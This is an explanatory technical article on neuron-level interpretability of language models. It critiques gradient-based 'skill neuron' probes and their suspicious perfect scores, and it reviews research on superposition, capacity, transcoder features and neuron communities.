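Every task has 8,000 questions, split into 6,000 for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 1,000 for the final test, except the task on stereotypes, which has 4,230 in total. The right answers are spread evenly over the options, so a classifier gains nothing by favouring one letter.

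For every question, NeurGrad estimates each neuron's slope for each candidate answer, so a four-option question gives four slopes per neuron, or about 1.4 million slopes for Llama2-7B. The researchers ran each task both with no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and with as many examples as there are options (few-shot).

### Three probes

Zhao and colleagues built three probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal values to find out what information those values contain.

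The polarity vote uses only the sign of each slope. The training questions show whether a neuron's slope for the right answer is usually positive or negative. On a new question, the neuron counts as a vote for every option whose slope has that sign. The magnitude vote compares the slopes across options. It keeps neurons for which the right answer consistently has the highest or the lowest slope, and each neuron's vote goes to the option in that position. Both probes rank the neurons by consistency and use the validation questions to choose how many to include, from 1 to 8,192.

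One of the named-entity questions gives a sentence about a baseball game and asks what type of name "Orioles" is: (a) a place, (b) an organisation, (c) miscellaneous or (d) a person. Here is an invented vote by three neurons, with slopes in arbitrary units:

| Neuron | Right answer usually has | a | b | c | d | Magnitude vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highest slope | +2 | +5 | −3 | −4 | b |
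| 2 | Lowest slope | −1 | −6 | +4 | +3 | b |
| 3 | Highest slope | +4 | +1 | −2 | −3 | a |

The magnitude vote picks b, the right answer, by two votes to one. If neurons 1 and 3 usually have positive slopes for the right answer and neuron 2 usually has a negative one, the polarity vote is a tie, because all three neurons support both a and b. With more than two options, the signs alone often don't identify a single answer.

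The third probe is a random forest of 100 decision trees. For each neuron, it receives only the position of the option with the largest slope. Each tree sorts questions by checking one neuron after another, and the forest combines the trees' predictions. Unlike a vote, a tree can use combinations of neurons. For example, it can treat neuron 5 as evidence for option b only when neuron 9 has its largest slope for option c.

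### What the probes scored

Zhao and colleagues compared the probes with random guessing and with the model's own answer, meaning the option to which the model gives the highest probability. These are some of the few-shot results for Llama2-7B, in percent:

| Task | Chance | Model's own answer | Polarity vote | Magnitude vote | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 50 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 96.6 |
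| Grammatical errors | 50 | 50.6 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 100 |
| Paraphrase | 50 | 52.4 | 81.8 | 82.1 | 100 |
| News topics | 25 | 58.8 | 70.6 | 68.9 | 81.2 |
| Identifying a language | 20 | 36.8 | 54.8 | 69.5 | 99.1 |
| Facts | 25 | 73.8 | 74.5 | 75.3 | 74.6 |
| Commonsense | 20 | 61.0 | 61.8 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| Dated facts | 25 | 26.0 | 25.0 | 41.1 | 100 |
| Average of all 22 tasks | 32 | 51.0 | 61.9 | 64.1 | 83.2 |

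The magnitude vote beat the model's own answer by 13 points on average, which Zhao and colleagues take as evidence that slopes capture language skills. But the gain is at most a few points on film reviews, facts and commonsense, and about 30 points on grammatical errors and paraphrase, where the model's own answers are at about chance.

The forest did even better, and the researchers concluded that interactions among neurons are crucial for representing skills. Most of the forest's lead over the magnitude vote comes from eight tasks with a score of exactly 100%. Without those tasks, its average lead falls from 19 points to 7.

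### Slopes against activations

The third comparison was with an activation-based probe of the kind that Wang and colleagues introduced with their skill neurons. Zhao and colleagues ran it alongside the magnitude vote on one task from each genre, using 1,024 training questions. The table gives the magnitude vote's accuracy minus the activation probe's, in percentage points:

| Model | News topics | Paraphrase | Hallucinations | Named entities | Commonsense | Multilingual facts |
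|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | −14.7 | −1.0 | −0.5 | +4.5 | +2.6 | +1.5 |
| Llama3.2-3B | −8.1 | −1.2 | −4.2 | −1.5 | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B | −7.1 | −0.6 | −0.9 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −10.3 | −1.6 | −4.8 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −1.0 |

Activations did better than slopes on news topics, paraphrase and hallucinations in all four models. Slopes did better on commonsense and multilingual facts in the Llama models but not in Qwen2.5. Most of the slopes' leads are small. If two probes disagree on 100 of 1,000 test questions, chance alone can put one a percentage point or two ahead.

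Zhao and colleagues suggest that models have learned simple linguistic knowledge to saturation, while complex knowledge remains undertrained and shows up better in the slopes. They did not test this. A simpler explanation may be how the questions assign answers to labels. In the news task, b always means sports, and in the paraphrase and hallucination tasks "yes" always means the same thing, so a neuron that activates on sports text, for example, predicts the answer. In the other three tasks, the options change or move from question to question, so b may mean "French" in one and "Russian" in the next. A neuron's activation then helps only if it reflects which letter is right for that question, and the advantage of activations disappears.

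They also argue that slopes suit tasks with many options, since a neuron has a separate slope for each answer token but only one activation. This is an advantage in principle, but activations outperformed slopes by the widest margin on the news task, which has four options.

### How many neurons, and which ones

With few-shot prompts, the magnitude vote did best with 256 neurons or fewer on 18 of the 22 tasks. For identifying toxic comments, it did best with four. The exceptions were the news topic task and three tasks about facts and commonsense, where it did best with 512 to 8,192 neurons. Zhao and colleagues infer that handling facts requires more diverse neurons.

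The zero-shot results don't support this. The best number of neurons was 4 for facts, 16 for commonsense, 4 for multilingual facts and 1,024 for film reviews. If accuracy barely changes with the number of neurons, chance variation in the validation set determines which number comes out best. The small numbers are also less surprising given that the procedure uses 6,000 labelled questions to choose from 352,256 neurons. Accuracy rose quickly with the first 128 training questions and slowly after that.

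Zhao and colleagues tested whether a skill depends on particular neurons. They ranked all of Llama2-7B's neurons by consistency, split the list into 5,504 groups of 64 and built a separate magnitude vote from each group. Accuracy fell only gradually from the highest-ranked groups to the lowest, and even the lowest did better than random guessing. They concluded that skill neurons are widely distributed and that other neurons can substitute for them.

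In a further test, the researchers wrote 12 versions of the prompt for the paraphrase task, with different instructions, worked examples and answer tokens. They found 32 skill neurons with one version and used them as a probe on another. The robustness score is this probe's accuracy above chance divided by that of a probe built for the new version. Chance is 50%, so if the probe from the first version scores 79% and the new version's own probe scores 81%, robustness is 29/31, or 0.94.

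Robustness was close to 1 when the instructions or examples changed, but it dropped a lot when the answers changed from "yes" and "no" to "a" and "b". The probe measures a neuron's effect on particular tokens. A neuron that represents "these two sentences mean the same" should carry that information whatever the answers are called, but it may affect "a" through a different route than "yes". The drop therefore doesn't rule out that some of these neurons represent paraphrase, but it does show that the probe's evidence is about their effects on particular words.

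### Why "yes" and "no" are mirror images

To explain why simple votes work so well, Zhao and colleagues examined the slopes on 6,000 paraphrase questions. For 97.2% of neurons, the slopes for "yes" and "no" had opposite signs, and the two slopes had a correlation of −0.9996. They interpreted this as strong polarity across the options.

It follows from arithmetic, because a neuron's slopes over the whole vocabulary add up to zero. If "yes" and "no" hold all the probability between them, whatever one gains the other must lose. Suppose "yes" has 60% and "no" has 40%, and a unit of activation adds 0.02 to the logit of "yes" and 0.05 to the logit of "no". The probability-weighted average of these increases is 0.032, and the softmax slope formula gives

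slope for "yes" = 0.6 × (0.02 − 0.032) = −0.0072

slope for "no" = 0.4 × (0.05 − 0.032) = +0.0072

The neuron raises both logits, but its slopes are exact opposites. They would be for any pair of logit effects, even random ones.

When other tokens hold a small share r of the probability, the two slopes add up to minus the slope of everything else, and the correlation moves slightly away from −1. Its value can be worked out for a simple case, in which "yes" and "no" are equally likely and a neuron's effects on their logits and on the rest are unrelated and of similar size:

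| Share r held by other tokens | Correlation between the two slopes |
|---|---|
| 1% | −0.9994 to −0.9998 |
| 10% | −0.94 to −0.98 |
| 50% | −0.14 to −0.60 |

The range depends on how many tokens share the remaining probability. The reported −0.9996 is what one would expect if "yes" and "no" together held about 99% of the probability. The 2.8% of neurons without opposite signs probably push both answers almost equally, so a small leftover or a rounding error decides the sign.

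The correlation therefore reflects the softmax and the prompt format. A neuron unrelated to paraphrase would show it just as clearly, and the correlation does not indicate whether the answer the neuron favours is correct.

The accuracies fit this account. If the two slopes are exact opposites, the higher one is always the positive one, so the polarity and magnitude votes become the same probe. On the six tasks with two options, the scores of the two votes differ by at most 0.3 points in the few-shot setting but by up to 4.7 points in the zero-shot setting. On the paraphrase task, the two zero-shot votes scored 76.4% and 79.2% even though both used 128 neurons. So without examples, a noticeable share of the probability probably went to tokens other than the two answers.

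### Larger slopes with worked examples

Summed over the 22 tasks, slopes were 5.36 times larger with few-shot prompts than with zero-shot prompts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because the examples activate the skill neurons.

If worked examples teach the model the answer format and raise an answer token's probability p from 5% to 50%, the factor p × (1 − p) in the slope formula grows from 0.0475 to 0.25. Every neuron's slope for that token would then be 5.3 times larger, even if no neuron's effect on the logits had changed. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has tested this explanation. Dividing each slope by p × (1 − p), or measuring the slopes of the logits, would distinguish the two explanations.

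### How much the probes add to the model's own output

NeurGrad calculates slopes by working backwards from the model's answer probabilities, so the slopes carry some information about those probabilities. To show that neurons represent a skill, a probe has to do better than the probabilities alone could.

The model's own answer is a weak baseline because it uses no training data, while the probes learn from thousands of labelled questions. In the zero-shot setting, Llama2-7B scored exactly 50.0% on grammatical errors and on paraphrase, which is the score a model gets on a balanced test if it gives the same answer every time. For example, a model that gave "yes" a probability of 35% on paraphrases and 20% on other pairs would always answer "no" and score 50%, but a classifier that learned from examples to set the threshold at 27% would score 100% from the same probabilities. On stereotypes,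 the model was right only 11% of the time, far below chance, so a classifier could do much better just by learning to avoid the option the model usually picks.

With four options, the probabilities can also affect the vote directly. Suppose the model gives its favourite option 70% and the other three 10% each, and each neuron pushes the four logits at random, regardless of the question. Under the softmax formula, the favourite has the highest slope for about 40% of these neurons and the lowest for another 40%, because the probability of a likelier token tends to change more in either direction. Each of the other options has the highest slope for only about 20%. A vote among 64 such neurons would usually pick the favourite, reproducing the model's own answer.

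This would explain why low-ranked groups of neurons still beat random guessing on these tasks, and why the magnitude vote adds so little where options change from question to question. In Qwen2.5-7B, the vote beat the model's own answer by 0.6 points on named entities and 0.1 on multilingual facts.

On a two-option question, however, the factor p × (1 − p) is the same for both answers, so a neuron's vote depends only on which answer its slope favours. NeurGrad obtains that slope by multiplying the gradient by the sign of the activation. For a neuron in the last layer, the write vector largely fixes which answer an increase in activation favours. The sign of the activation is the main thing that changes between questions, so the neuron's vote depends mainly on whether its activation is above or below zero.

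On such tasks, the slope probe is therefore partly an activation probe with its threshold at zero, at least for late neurons. Consistent with this, the two probes agree to within 1.6 points on paraphrase in all four models. These neurons may well carry information about paraphrase that the final answer does not show, but the evidence for it would then come from their activations, and the success of the vote would be only weak evidence about linear control.

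A better baseline would be a classifier trained on the same questions using only the answer tokens' probabilities as input. If it matched the votes, the slopes would add no information beyond what the output contains.

### The perfect scores

The random forest answered every test question correctly on eight of the 22 tasks in the zero-shot setting and eight in the few-shot setting. Zhao and colleagues do not explain these perfect scores. A probe with 99.7% accuracy would answer 1,000 questions without an error only about 5% of the time.

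The result on dated facts is the hardest to believe. This task asks, for example, in which of four years a politician held a seat in the US House of Representatives. Llama2-7B was right 24% of the time without examples and 26% with them, about the same as guessing (25%). The forest scored 100% in both cases. The researchers drew the three wrong options at random from the other years between 2009 and 2020, apparently without checking whether the statement was also true in those years. If a statement holds in three of the twelve years, about half of its questions would contain a second true option. Even someone who knew every fact would have to guess on those questions and could not score 100%.

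Amazon star ratings, another task with a perfect few-shot score, have a similar problem because two customers can write nearly the same review and give different numbers of stars.

The forest's perfect scores also vary between settings in ways they should not if they reflected real skills. On facts, the forest scored 100% without examples and 74.6% with them, although examples raised the model's own accuracy from 51% to 74%. With examples, the forest's score on multilingual parts of speech rose from 77% to 100%, but it scored only 65.5% on the English version.

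Another test traded the number of trees against their depth. All eight tasks with perfect few-shot scores did best with a depth limit of 128 levels or more. For dated facts, the best limit was 1,024 levels, which left room for only one tree. Thirteen levels of even splits are enough to give each of 6,000 training questions its own branch, so a much deeper tree would be splitting off a few questions at a time, much like memorising them. However, the actual trees may have been shallower than these limits, and if several settings reached 100%, the choice among them means little.

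Memorising can't produce a perfect score on new questions. A forest that merely overfits does very well on its training questions and poorly on the test. There are at least three ways in which a mistake could turn that into 100%, though nothing published shows that any of them happened. The researchers may have scored some forests on questions used in training. The same questions may appear in both the training and the test sets. Or information about the right answer may have entered the features, for instance through the order in which the program stored the candidate answers. Each would leave a different trace:

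| Possible cause | Score if labels are random | Check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Real information in the slopes | Chance | Score stays high after the other checks |
| Testing on training questions | About 100% | Random labels |
| Repeated questions | Above chance, if copies share a label | Random labels; counting repeats |
| Answer built into the features | Chance | Slopes from an untrained model |

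Repeats alone would explain a perfect score only if nearly every test question had a copy in the training set.

### Control tasks

Random labels are a standard check on probes. Hewitt and Liang introduced them in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), which gives each word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random labels. None of the three baselines for the slope probes controls for memorisation.

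*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best solution to such a control task is to memorise each word's label and guess the most common label for new words. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, adds that it is less clear how to apply the idea to properties of whole sentences, and most MCEval8K questions are about whole sentences or longer texts. If every test question is new, memorised labels cannot help, so the forest should score at chance on random labels. A higher score would point to a fault in the experiment. Belinkov also notes that probes can extract much information even from random features, so the untrained-model check should compare the trained and untrained models' scores instead of expecting the untrained model to score at chance.

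*Cosine Misleads* (2026) used such a control to test a probe that reads the answer letter from inside models that process both images and text. The probe's design is close to that of the MCEval8K probes. The control gave each question a fixed random letter from A to D. At one position in the text, the probe's selectivity was above 25 percentage points in all five versions of the model. At another, it was below 10 points, which fits the paper's claim that this position carries no information about the answer.

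In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes scored a perfect 1.000 on an artificial task about nested brackets, while the control probes stayed at their baseline of about 0.24. A perfect score therefore does not by itself indicate an error. However, every question in an artificial task has exactly one right answer, unlike star ratings or years drawn at random.

A control also detects only the shortcut it is designed to reproduce. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports probes that predict, from a model's internal state partway through its reasoning, whether it can solve the problem. Such a probe could score well by recognising how far along the reasoning is. To test for this, the control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other link between states and labels. All 50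 probes for the main results still did better than their controls.

Baselines for the slope probes could imitate shortcuts such as copying the model's answer probabilities or recognising repeated questions. Anyone can check for repeated questions by counting how many test questions also appear in the training set, because Hugging Face's *MCEval8K* page offers the benchmark's files for download under an open licence.

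## What a neuron writes, and how many things it can carry

A neuron's slope changes from prompt to prompt, but its write vector is fixed after training, so researchers can learn something about the neuron's effect on the output without running the model.

### Reading a write vector as words

To get a token's logit, the model multiplies the final vector, entry by entry, with the token's stored vector and adds up the products. The same calculation works for a write vector v alone:

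z = vU

where U is the table of stored token vectors. The list z has one number per token, the amount that one unit of activation adds directly to that token's logit (leaving out the final rescaling). The neuron promotes the tokens with the highest numbers and suppresses those with the lowest. Researchers call this list the neuron's vocabulary projection.

Here is an invented neuron with the write vector (0.4, −0.1, 0.3), in a model that has only three tokens:

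| Token | Stored vector | Direct effect on the logit per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | (1, 0, 2) | +1.0 |
| Paris | (1, 2, 0) | +0.2 |
| until | (−1, 1, −1) | −0.8 |

For a neuron in the last layer, these numbers are the logit slopes in the softmax formula. The projection lists "Paris" as a promoted token, but the probability of "Paris" can fall because the logit of "Tokyo" rises more.

The projection captures only a neuron's direct effect on the output. A neuron in an early layer that activates on plural nouns can make "are" more likely by activating later neurons that promote plural verbs, even if its own write vector is unrelated to "are". Its token list may then look random even though the model depends on the neuron.

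### Several groups of words in one write vector

The list for a single neuron often mixes unrelated families of words. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, tried to separate them using the weights alone. They start from kurtosis, a measure of how much a list of numbers is dominated by a few extreme values:

kurtosis = average of ((z − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ − 3

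If a neuron strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the rest, its vocabulary projection has high kurtosis, whereas a bell curve has a kurtosis of zero. The ROTATE method searches for a direction close to the neuron's weight vector whose vocabulary projection has the highest possible kurtosis. It then hides the tokens that stand out in that projection and searches again, 50 times in all. Avrahamy and colleagues call the resulting directions vocabulary channels.

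Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B shows what this looks like. Its activation can take either sign, and the two signs go with different texts and different words:

| Activation | Text that produces it | Words the neuron then promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Code with comparisons, statements about plus and minus | "negative", "positive"; closing brackets; dashes |
| Negative | "it wasn't until 1817 that the city..." | "wasn't", "didn't"; "until" in several languages; "wait", "waiting" |

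To test whether the channels in write vectors are separate, Avrahamy and colleagues had the model decode the vectors. They gave it a short prompt in which each item is followed by a copy of itself, replaced the last item with a greatly enlarged write vector, and counted the words the model produced. For neuron 9005, about 18% of the words came from the "wasn't" channel, and removing that channel from the write vector lowered the figure to 2%. Over 100 neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, removing a channel reduced the words from that channel by 87% to 90% on average. Removing a different channel of the same neuron increased them by 14% to 24%.

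Results in the second comparison varied widely around their averages, with standard deviations of 55 to 60 percentage points, so removing one channel often changed another considerably. The test also uses a vector hundreds of times larger than the original, in a place where the neuron never writes. It is therefore weaker evidence about what the neuron does on ordinary text than about what its write vector contains.

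The channels don't account for everything a neuron does. Between 46% and 71% of the channel descriptions correctly predicted which sentences would activate the neuron more strongly, compared with 17% to 25% of random descriptions. The method also misses neurons whose effects don't line up with the vocabulary, such as those that adjust the model's confidence. Because the method always runs for 50 rounds, the number of channels doesn't show how many concepts a neuron carries.

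The tokens in a channel may also have little to do with the neuron's direct effect. In a check on 20 Gemma neurons, which used gate weights instead of write vectors, 97% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 of the neuron's own projection. Their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as evidence that the channels reveal words hidden in the plain projection. But tokens unrelated to the neuron would also have a median rank near the middle, as would a mixture of strongly promoted and strongly suppressed tokens.

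A neuron has a single activation, which scales its whole write vector, so it can't write one channel without the others. Raising the activation of neuron 9005 makes "positive" more likely and "until" less likely at the same time, at least by the direct route. A researcher who tracks only "until" would find a slope and could mistake the neuron for an "until" neuron.

### More features than neurons

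Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied why a neuron would mix unrelated things in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Their working definition of a feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", that a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron. In their picture, each feature corresponds to a direction, and the network represents several features at once by adding their directions together.

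A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles. A network can store more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. The overlap causes interference, so when one feature is present, the features that overlap with it seem to be slightly present too. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then rarely occur together.

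Elhage and colleagues showed this in a tiny network that had to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not store the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

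The number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions in a space. A language model with thousands of neurons per layer could therefore store far more features than it has neurons, with little interference between any two. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far the results from their toy networks apply to real ones.

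A neuron can respond to several features even without superposition. For example, two features could have directions at right angles to each other, each at 45 degrees to the axes of the same two neurons. The features wouldn't interfere, but each neuron would respond to both. The nonlinearity in a feed-forward block makes features more likely to line up with single neurons but doesn't force them to.

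### Capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, give a formula for how much room each feature gets. If w_i is the direction of feature i, its capacity is

C_i = (w_i · w_i)² / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. The numerator depends only on the feature's own length, and the denominator grows with its overlap with the others. Capacity is 1 for a feature that overlaps with nothing and approaches 0 as the overlap grows. The capacities of all features add up to at most the number of dimensions.

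Take three features in two neurons, with directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The product of each direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. The capacity of each feature is therefore 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 2/3, and the three together use up the two available dimensions. The same formula gives the capacities in the other arrangements:

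| Arrangement in two neurons | Features | Capacity of each |
|---|---|---|
| Right angles | 2 | 1 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2/3 |
| Two opposite pairs | 4 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2/5 |

Capacity can also mean the share of variation in a feature's readout that comes from the feature itself. Suppose a later layer reads off feature A by taking the dot product of the two activations with A's direction. If the features vary independently and by the same amount, two thirds of the variation in the result comes from A, and one third is interference from B and C.

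Now suppose an experimenter changes one neuron and reads off all three features in this way:

| Change | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 up by 1 | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Neuron 1 down by 1 | −1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Neuron 2 up by 1 | 0 | +0.87 | −0.87 |

Every entry is exactly proportional to the change, so a sweep over neuron 1 would give a straight line for each feature, with a correlation of 1 or −1. If the experimenter measured only feature A, neuron 1 would look like a clean, reliable control for A, and the line would not show that the neuron also carries B and C. A linear response therefore doesn't show whether a neuron carries one feature or several.

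This is also why superposition needs sparsity. If all three features are present at equal strength, their directions add up to (0, 0), the same as if none were present. When each feature is present 10% of the time, 90% of the inputs that have any of the features have just one. When each is present half the time, this drops to 43%.

Scherlis and colleagues worked out which features get their own dimension in a small network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features. Training effectively gives capacity to whichever feature reduces the error most, so some features get a full dimension, some share dimensions and the network ignores the rest. More features share when they are sparser. If each is present 10% of the time, features share when their importance is between 22% and 100% of the level that earns a full dimension. If each is present 1% of the time, the lower limit falls to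 2%. If each is present more than a third of the time, none share.

The limit on total capacity also applies to the write vectors. Llama2-7B has 86 of them for every dimension of the residual stream, so their average capacity under Scherlis and colleagues' formula is at most 1.2% of a dimension.

### A balance of many neurons, or a hundred

Zhao and colleagues used the word "capacity" more loosely in the title of their 2024 report, to mean neurons' ability to represent skills. They derived a "Dynamic Knowledge Store Hypothesis" from the even split between positive and negative neurons and from slopes spread over nearly the whole network. It holds that neurons represent a piece of knowledge as a balanced state, which changes in the activations can rearrange. For example, raising the activations of positive and negative neurons together can change the activation pattern while leaving the output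 probability the same.

The example is correct, but it would hold for almost any network. If one neuron has a slope of 0.01 and another has a slope of −0.02, raising the first by 2 and the second by 1 leaves the probability unchanged. A large model has hundreds of thousands of activations per token position and only one probability for the target token, so there must be countless ways to change the activations without changing the probability. The hypothesis is informative about how models store knowledge only if a model uses many such patterns for the same fact, and slopes can't show that.

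Arora and colleagues found evidence for small groups in a different task, subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They used sentence openings such as "The parents", after which "are" should be more likely than "is", and paired each with a version in which the noun had the other grammatical number. They scored each neuron by the change in its activation between the two versions, multiplied by a corrected gradient of the logit gap between the two verbs. They selected neurons on 300 pairs and tested them on 40 new ones.

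In the test, they kept the top-ranked neurons as they were and set all the others to their averages. The score, called faithfulness, is

faithfulness = (gap with the selected neurons − gap with none) / (gap in the full model − gap with none)

If the gap is 4 logits in the full model, 0 with every neuron at its average, and 3.6 with only the selected neurons active, faithfulness is 0.9. Arora and colleagues also did the reverse, setting only the selected neurons to their averages, which should remove the gap if the selection is complete. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. These counts treat the same neuron at two token positions as two. The model has 458,752 neurons in total.

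The other neurons were set to their average values, not removed, so they still supplied whatever they add to every sentence of this kind. The result therefore means that about 100 neurons carry the difference between singular and plural, not that the model could produce a verb with only those neurons.

Slopes spread over the whole network don't rule out such a small group, because they measure possible influence and not contribution. An invented model shows how far apart the two can be. It has 350,000 ordinary neurons and 100 that handle agreement:

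| | 350,000 ordinary neurons | 100 agreement neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each slope | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| Predicted rise if every neuron moves one unit in the helpful direction | 35 points | 10 points |
| Actual difference in activation between "the key" and "the keys" | 0.1, in random directions | 2, in the helpful direction |
| Contribution to the choice of verb | About 0.006 points | 20 points |

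Together, the ordinary neurons could have more influence, but their actual contributions are tiny and mostly cancel out, so nearly all of the difference comes from 100 neurons.

Agreement may also be easier for a small group of neurons than factual recall, which Zhao and colleagues studied. Arora and colleagues offer a closer comparison, using a task where Llama 3.1 8B names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the total logit of the model's top candidates. They picked 23 of these with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons for saying a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. This supports the roles they assigned to the groups, but it is weaker evidence than the agreement test, which showed that the selected neurons were enough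 for agreement.

### Transcoder features that match single neurons

Because of superposition, many researchers gave up on neurons and trained a second network to find cleaner units. One such network, a transcoder, learns to imitate one feed-forward block using many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. Each unit, also called a feature, has an encoder direction that activates it and a decoder vector that it writes.

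Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the features of 13 published transcoders with the neurons of the blocks they imitate, in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They called a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder had cosines above about 0.6 with the input and output weights, respectively, of the same neuron. Random directions almost never overlap this much.

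At a layer two thirds of the way through each Gemma 3 model, neuron features made up these shares of a transcoder with 262,144 units:

| Model | Share of all units | Share of all activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

In the other transcoders, neuron features accounted for 38% to 67% of activations. They are a minority of the units, but they are active more than ten times as often as the others. The early layers have almost no neuron features.

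Neuron features also match what the block computes better than the rest of the transcoder does. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobian (the table of slopes) of a Gemma 3 4B block with that of its transcoder, using a score that equals 1 when the two are proportional. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3, the neuron features alone scored the same, and all the other features together scored 0.05. In Llama-3.1-8B, they removed the contributions of features matching 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues (2026) had linked to addition, which cut the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

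They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With about 32,000 units, 9,800 features appeared in both runs, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million units, 22,000 appeared in both, and 10,500 of those were neuron features. Neuron features therefore made up most of the features that appeared in both runs for the small transcoders, and about half for the largest.

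The share of neuron features depends on how the transcoder is trained. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoders at the neurons' own directions instead of random ones, the share of features with an encoder cosine above 0.5 rose from 11% to 92%, and the transcoder imitated the block almost as well. Because these two very different sets of features do almost equally well on the training objective, a count of neuron features in one transcoder isn't a reliable measure of how many neurons stand for a single thing.

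Superposition is also still present. The texts that activate a neuron most strongly had as much in common as those that activate a transcoder feature, but the neurons' texts had clearly less in common when weaker activations were included. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the transcoder had a feature that responded to the phrase 76% of the time, while the neurons almost never did. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons in layer 22 that also respond to unrelated things. Combining two to four neurons gave the transcoder cleaner "red" features.

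A neuron can have one clear meaning at high activations and several at low ones. Its write vector is the same for all of these meanings, so later layers can tell them apart only by what other neurons add.

### Groups of neurons

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for such combinations without choosing the behaviours in advance. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, mostly web text, Wikipedia and mathematics. For each prompt, they estimated every neuron's contribution at the last token as the size of its activation times the gradient of the top prediction's log-probability. They kept the five neurons with the largest estimates in each of the first 30 layers, linked neurons that appeared together unusually often, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the resulting network into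 groups.

They then tested the groups, of up to 128 neurons each, on ten million new prompts. They measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions before and after an intervention, which is 0 if the predictions don't change. A group passed on a prompt if setting it to zero changed the prediction a lot (a divergence of at least 0.7), while keeping it and setting the other neurons in the same layers to zero changed the prediction little (at most 0.2). Removing the whole set of layers also had to have a large effect, since otherwise a small change when keeping the group would not show that the group mattered. The researchers always kept a few of 17 "always on" neurons, which were among the top scorers on more than 20% of prompts.

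One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. On prompts ending in "an", removing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four "always on" neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, gave 0.053. Other groups close brackets, copy names from earlier in the text, add or multiply numbers, and complete fixed phrases such as "each other".

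On 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one group passed the tests for at least one layer, compared with 3% for shuffled groups. For 3.3% of prompts, a single group passed for a set of 12 or more layers. About nine in ten prompts remain unexplained, though some may depend on groups the method can't find, for instance because it looks only at the last token.

Most groups that Shilov and colleagues classified handle common phrases (42%) or suppress particular tokens (20%). Retrieval and computation, the category closest to factual recall, also includes arithmetic, yet it makes up only 3.7% of the groups and 2.9% of the prompts they explain. The evidence for small groups is therefore most limited for factual knowledge, the subject of Zhao and colleagues' hypothesis.

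The "an" group also shows how measurements on single neurons can miss a group's effect. With all six neurons, the average divergence on a sample of 100 prompts was 0.06, and removing any one of them left it between 0.06 and 0.07. Removing all six raised it to 4.56. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting.

The softmax alone could produce such a pattern. Imagine that without the group, words starting with a consonant lead those starting with a vowel by 5 logits, and that each of the six neurons moves the gap by 2 logits towards the vowels:

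| Neurons removed | Lead of vowel words, in logits | Probability of a vowel word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +7 | 99.9% |
| 1 | +5 | 99.3% |
| 2 | +3 | 95% |
| 3 | +1 | 73% |
| 4 | −1 | 27% |
| 5 | −3 | 5% |
| 6 | −5 | 0.7% |

Every neuron in this example has the same linear effect on the logits. Removing one changes the probability by 0.6 percentage points, but removing all six changes it by 99. Each neuron's slope in probability would also be tiny, because the probability is already close to 1. A neuron with a negligible slope can therefore belong to a group that the prediction depends on almost entirely.

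The real neurons contribute less equally. Keeping only the one in layer 14 reduced the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, but the others can make up for it when it is removed. Redundancy also varies between groups. In a group of seven neurons that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

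## Single neurons that change a model's behaviour

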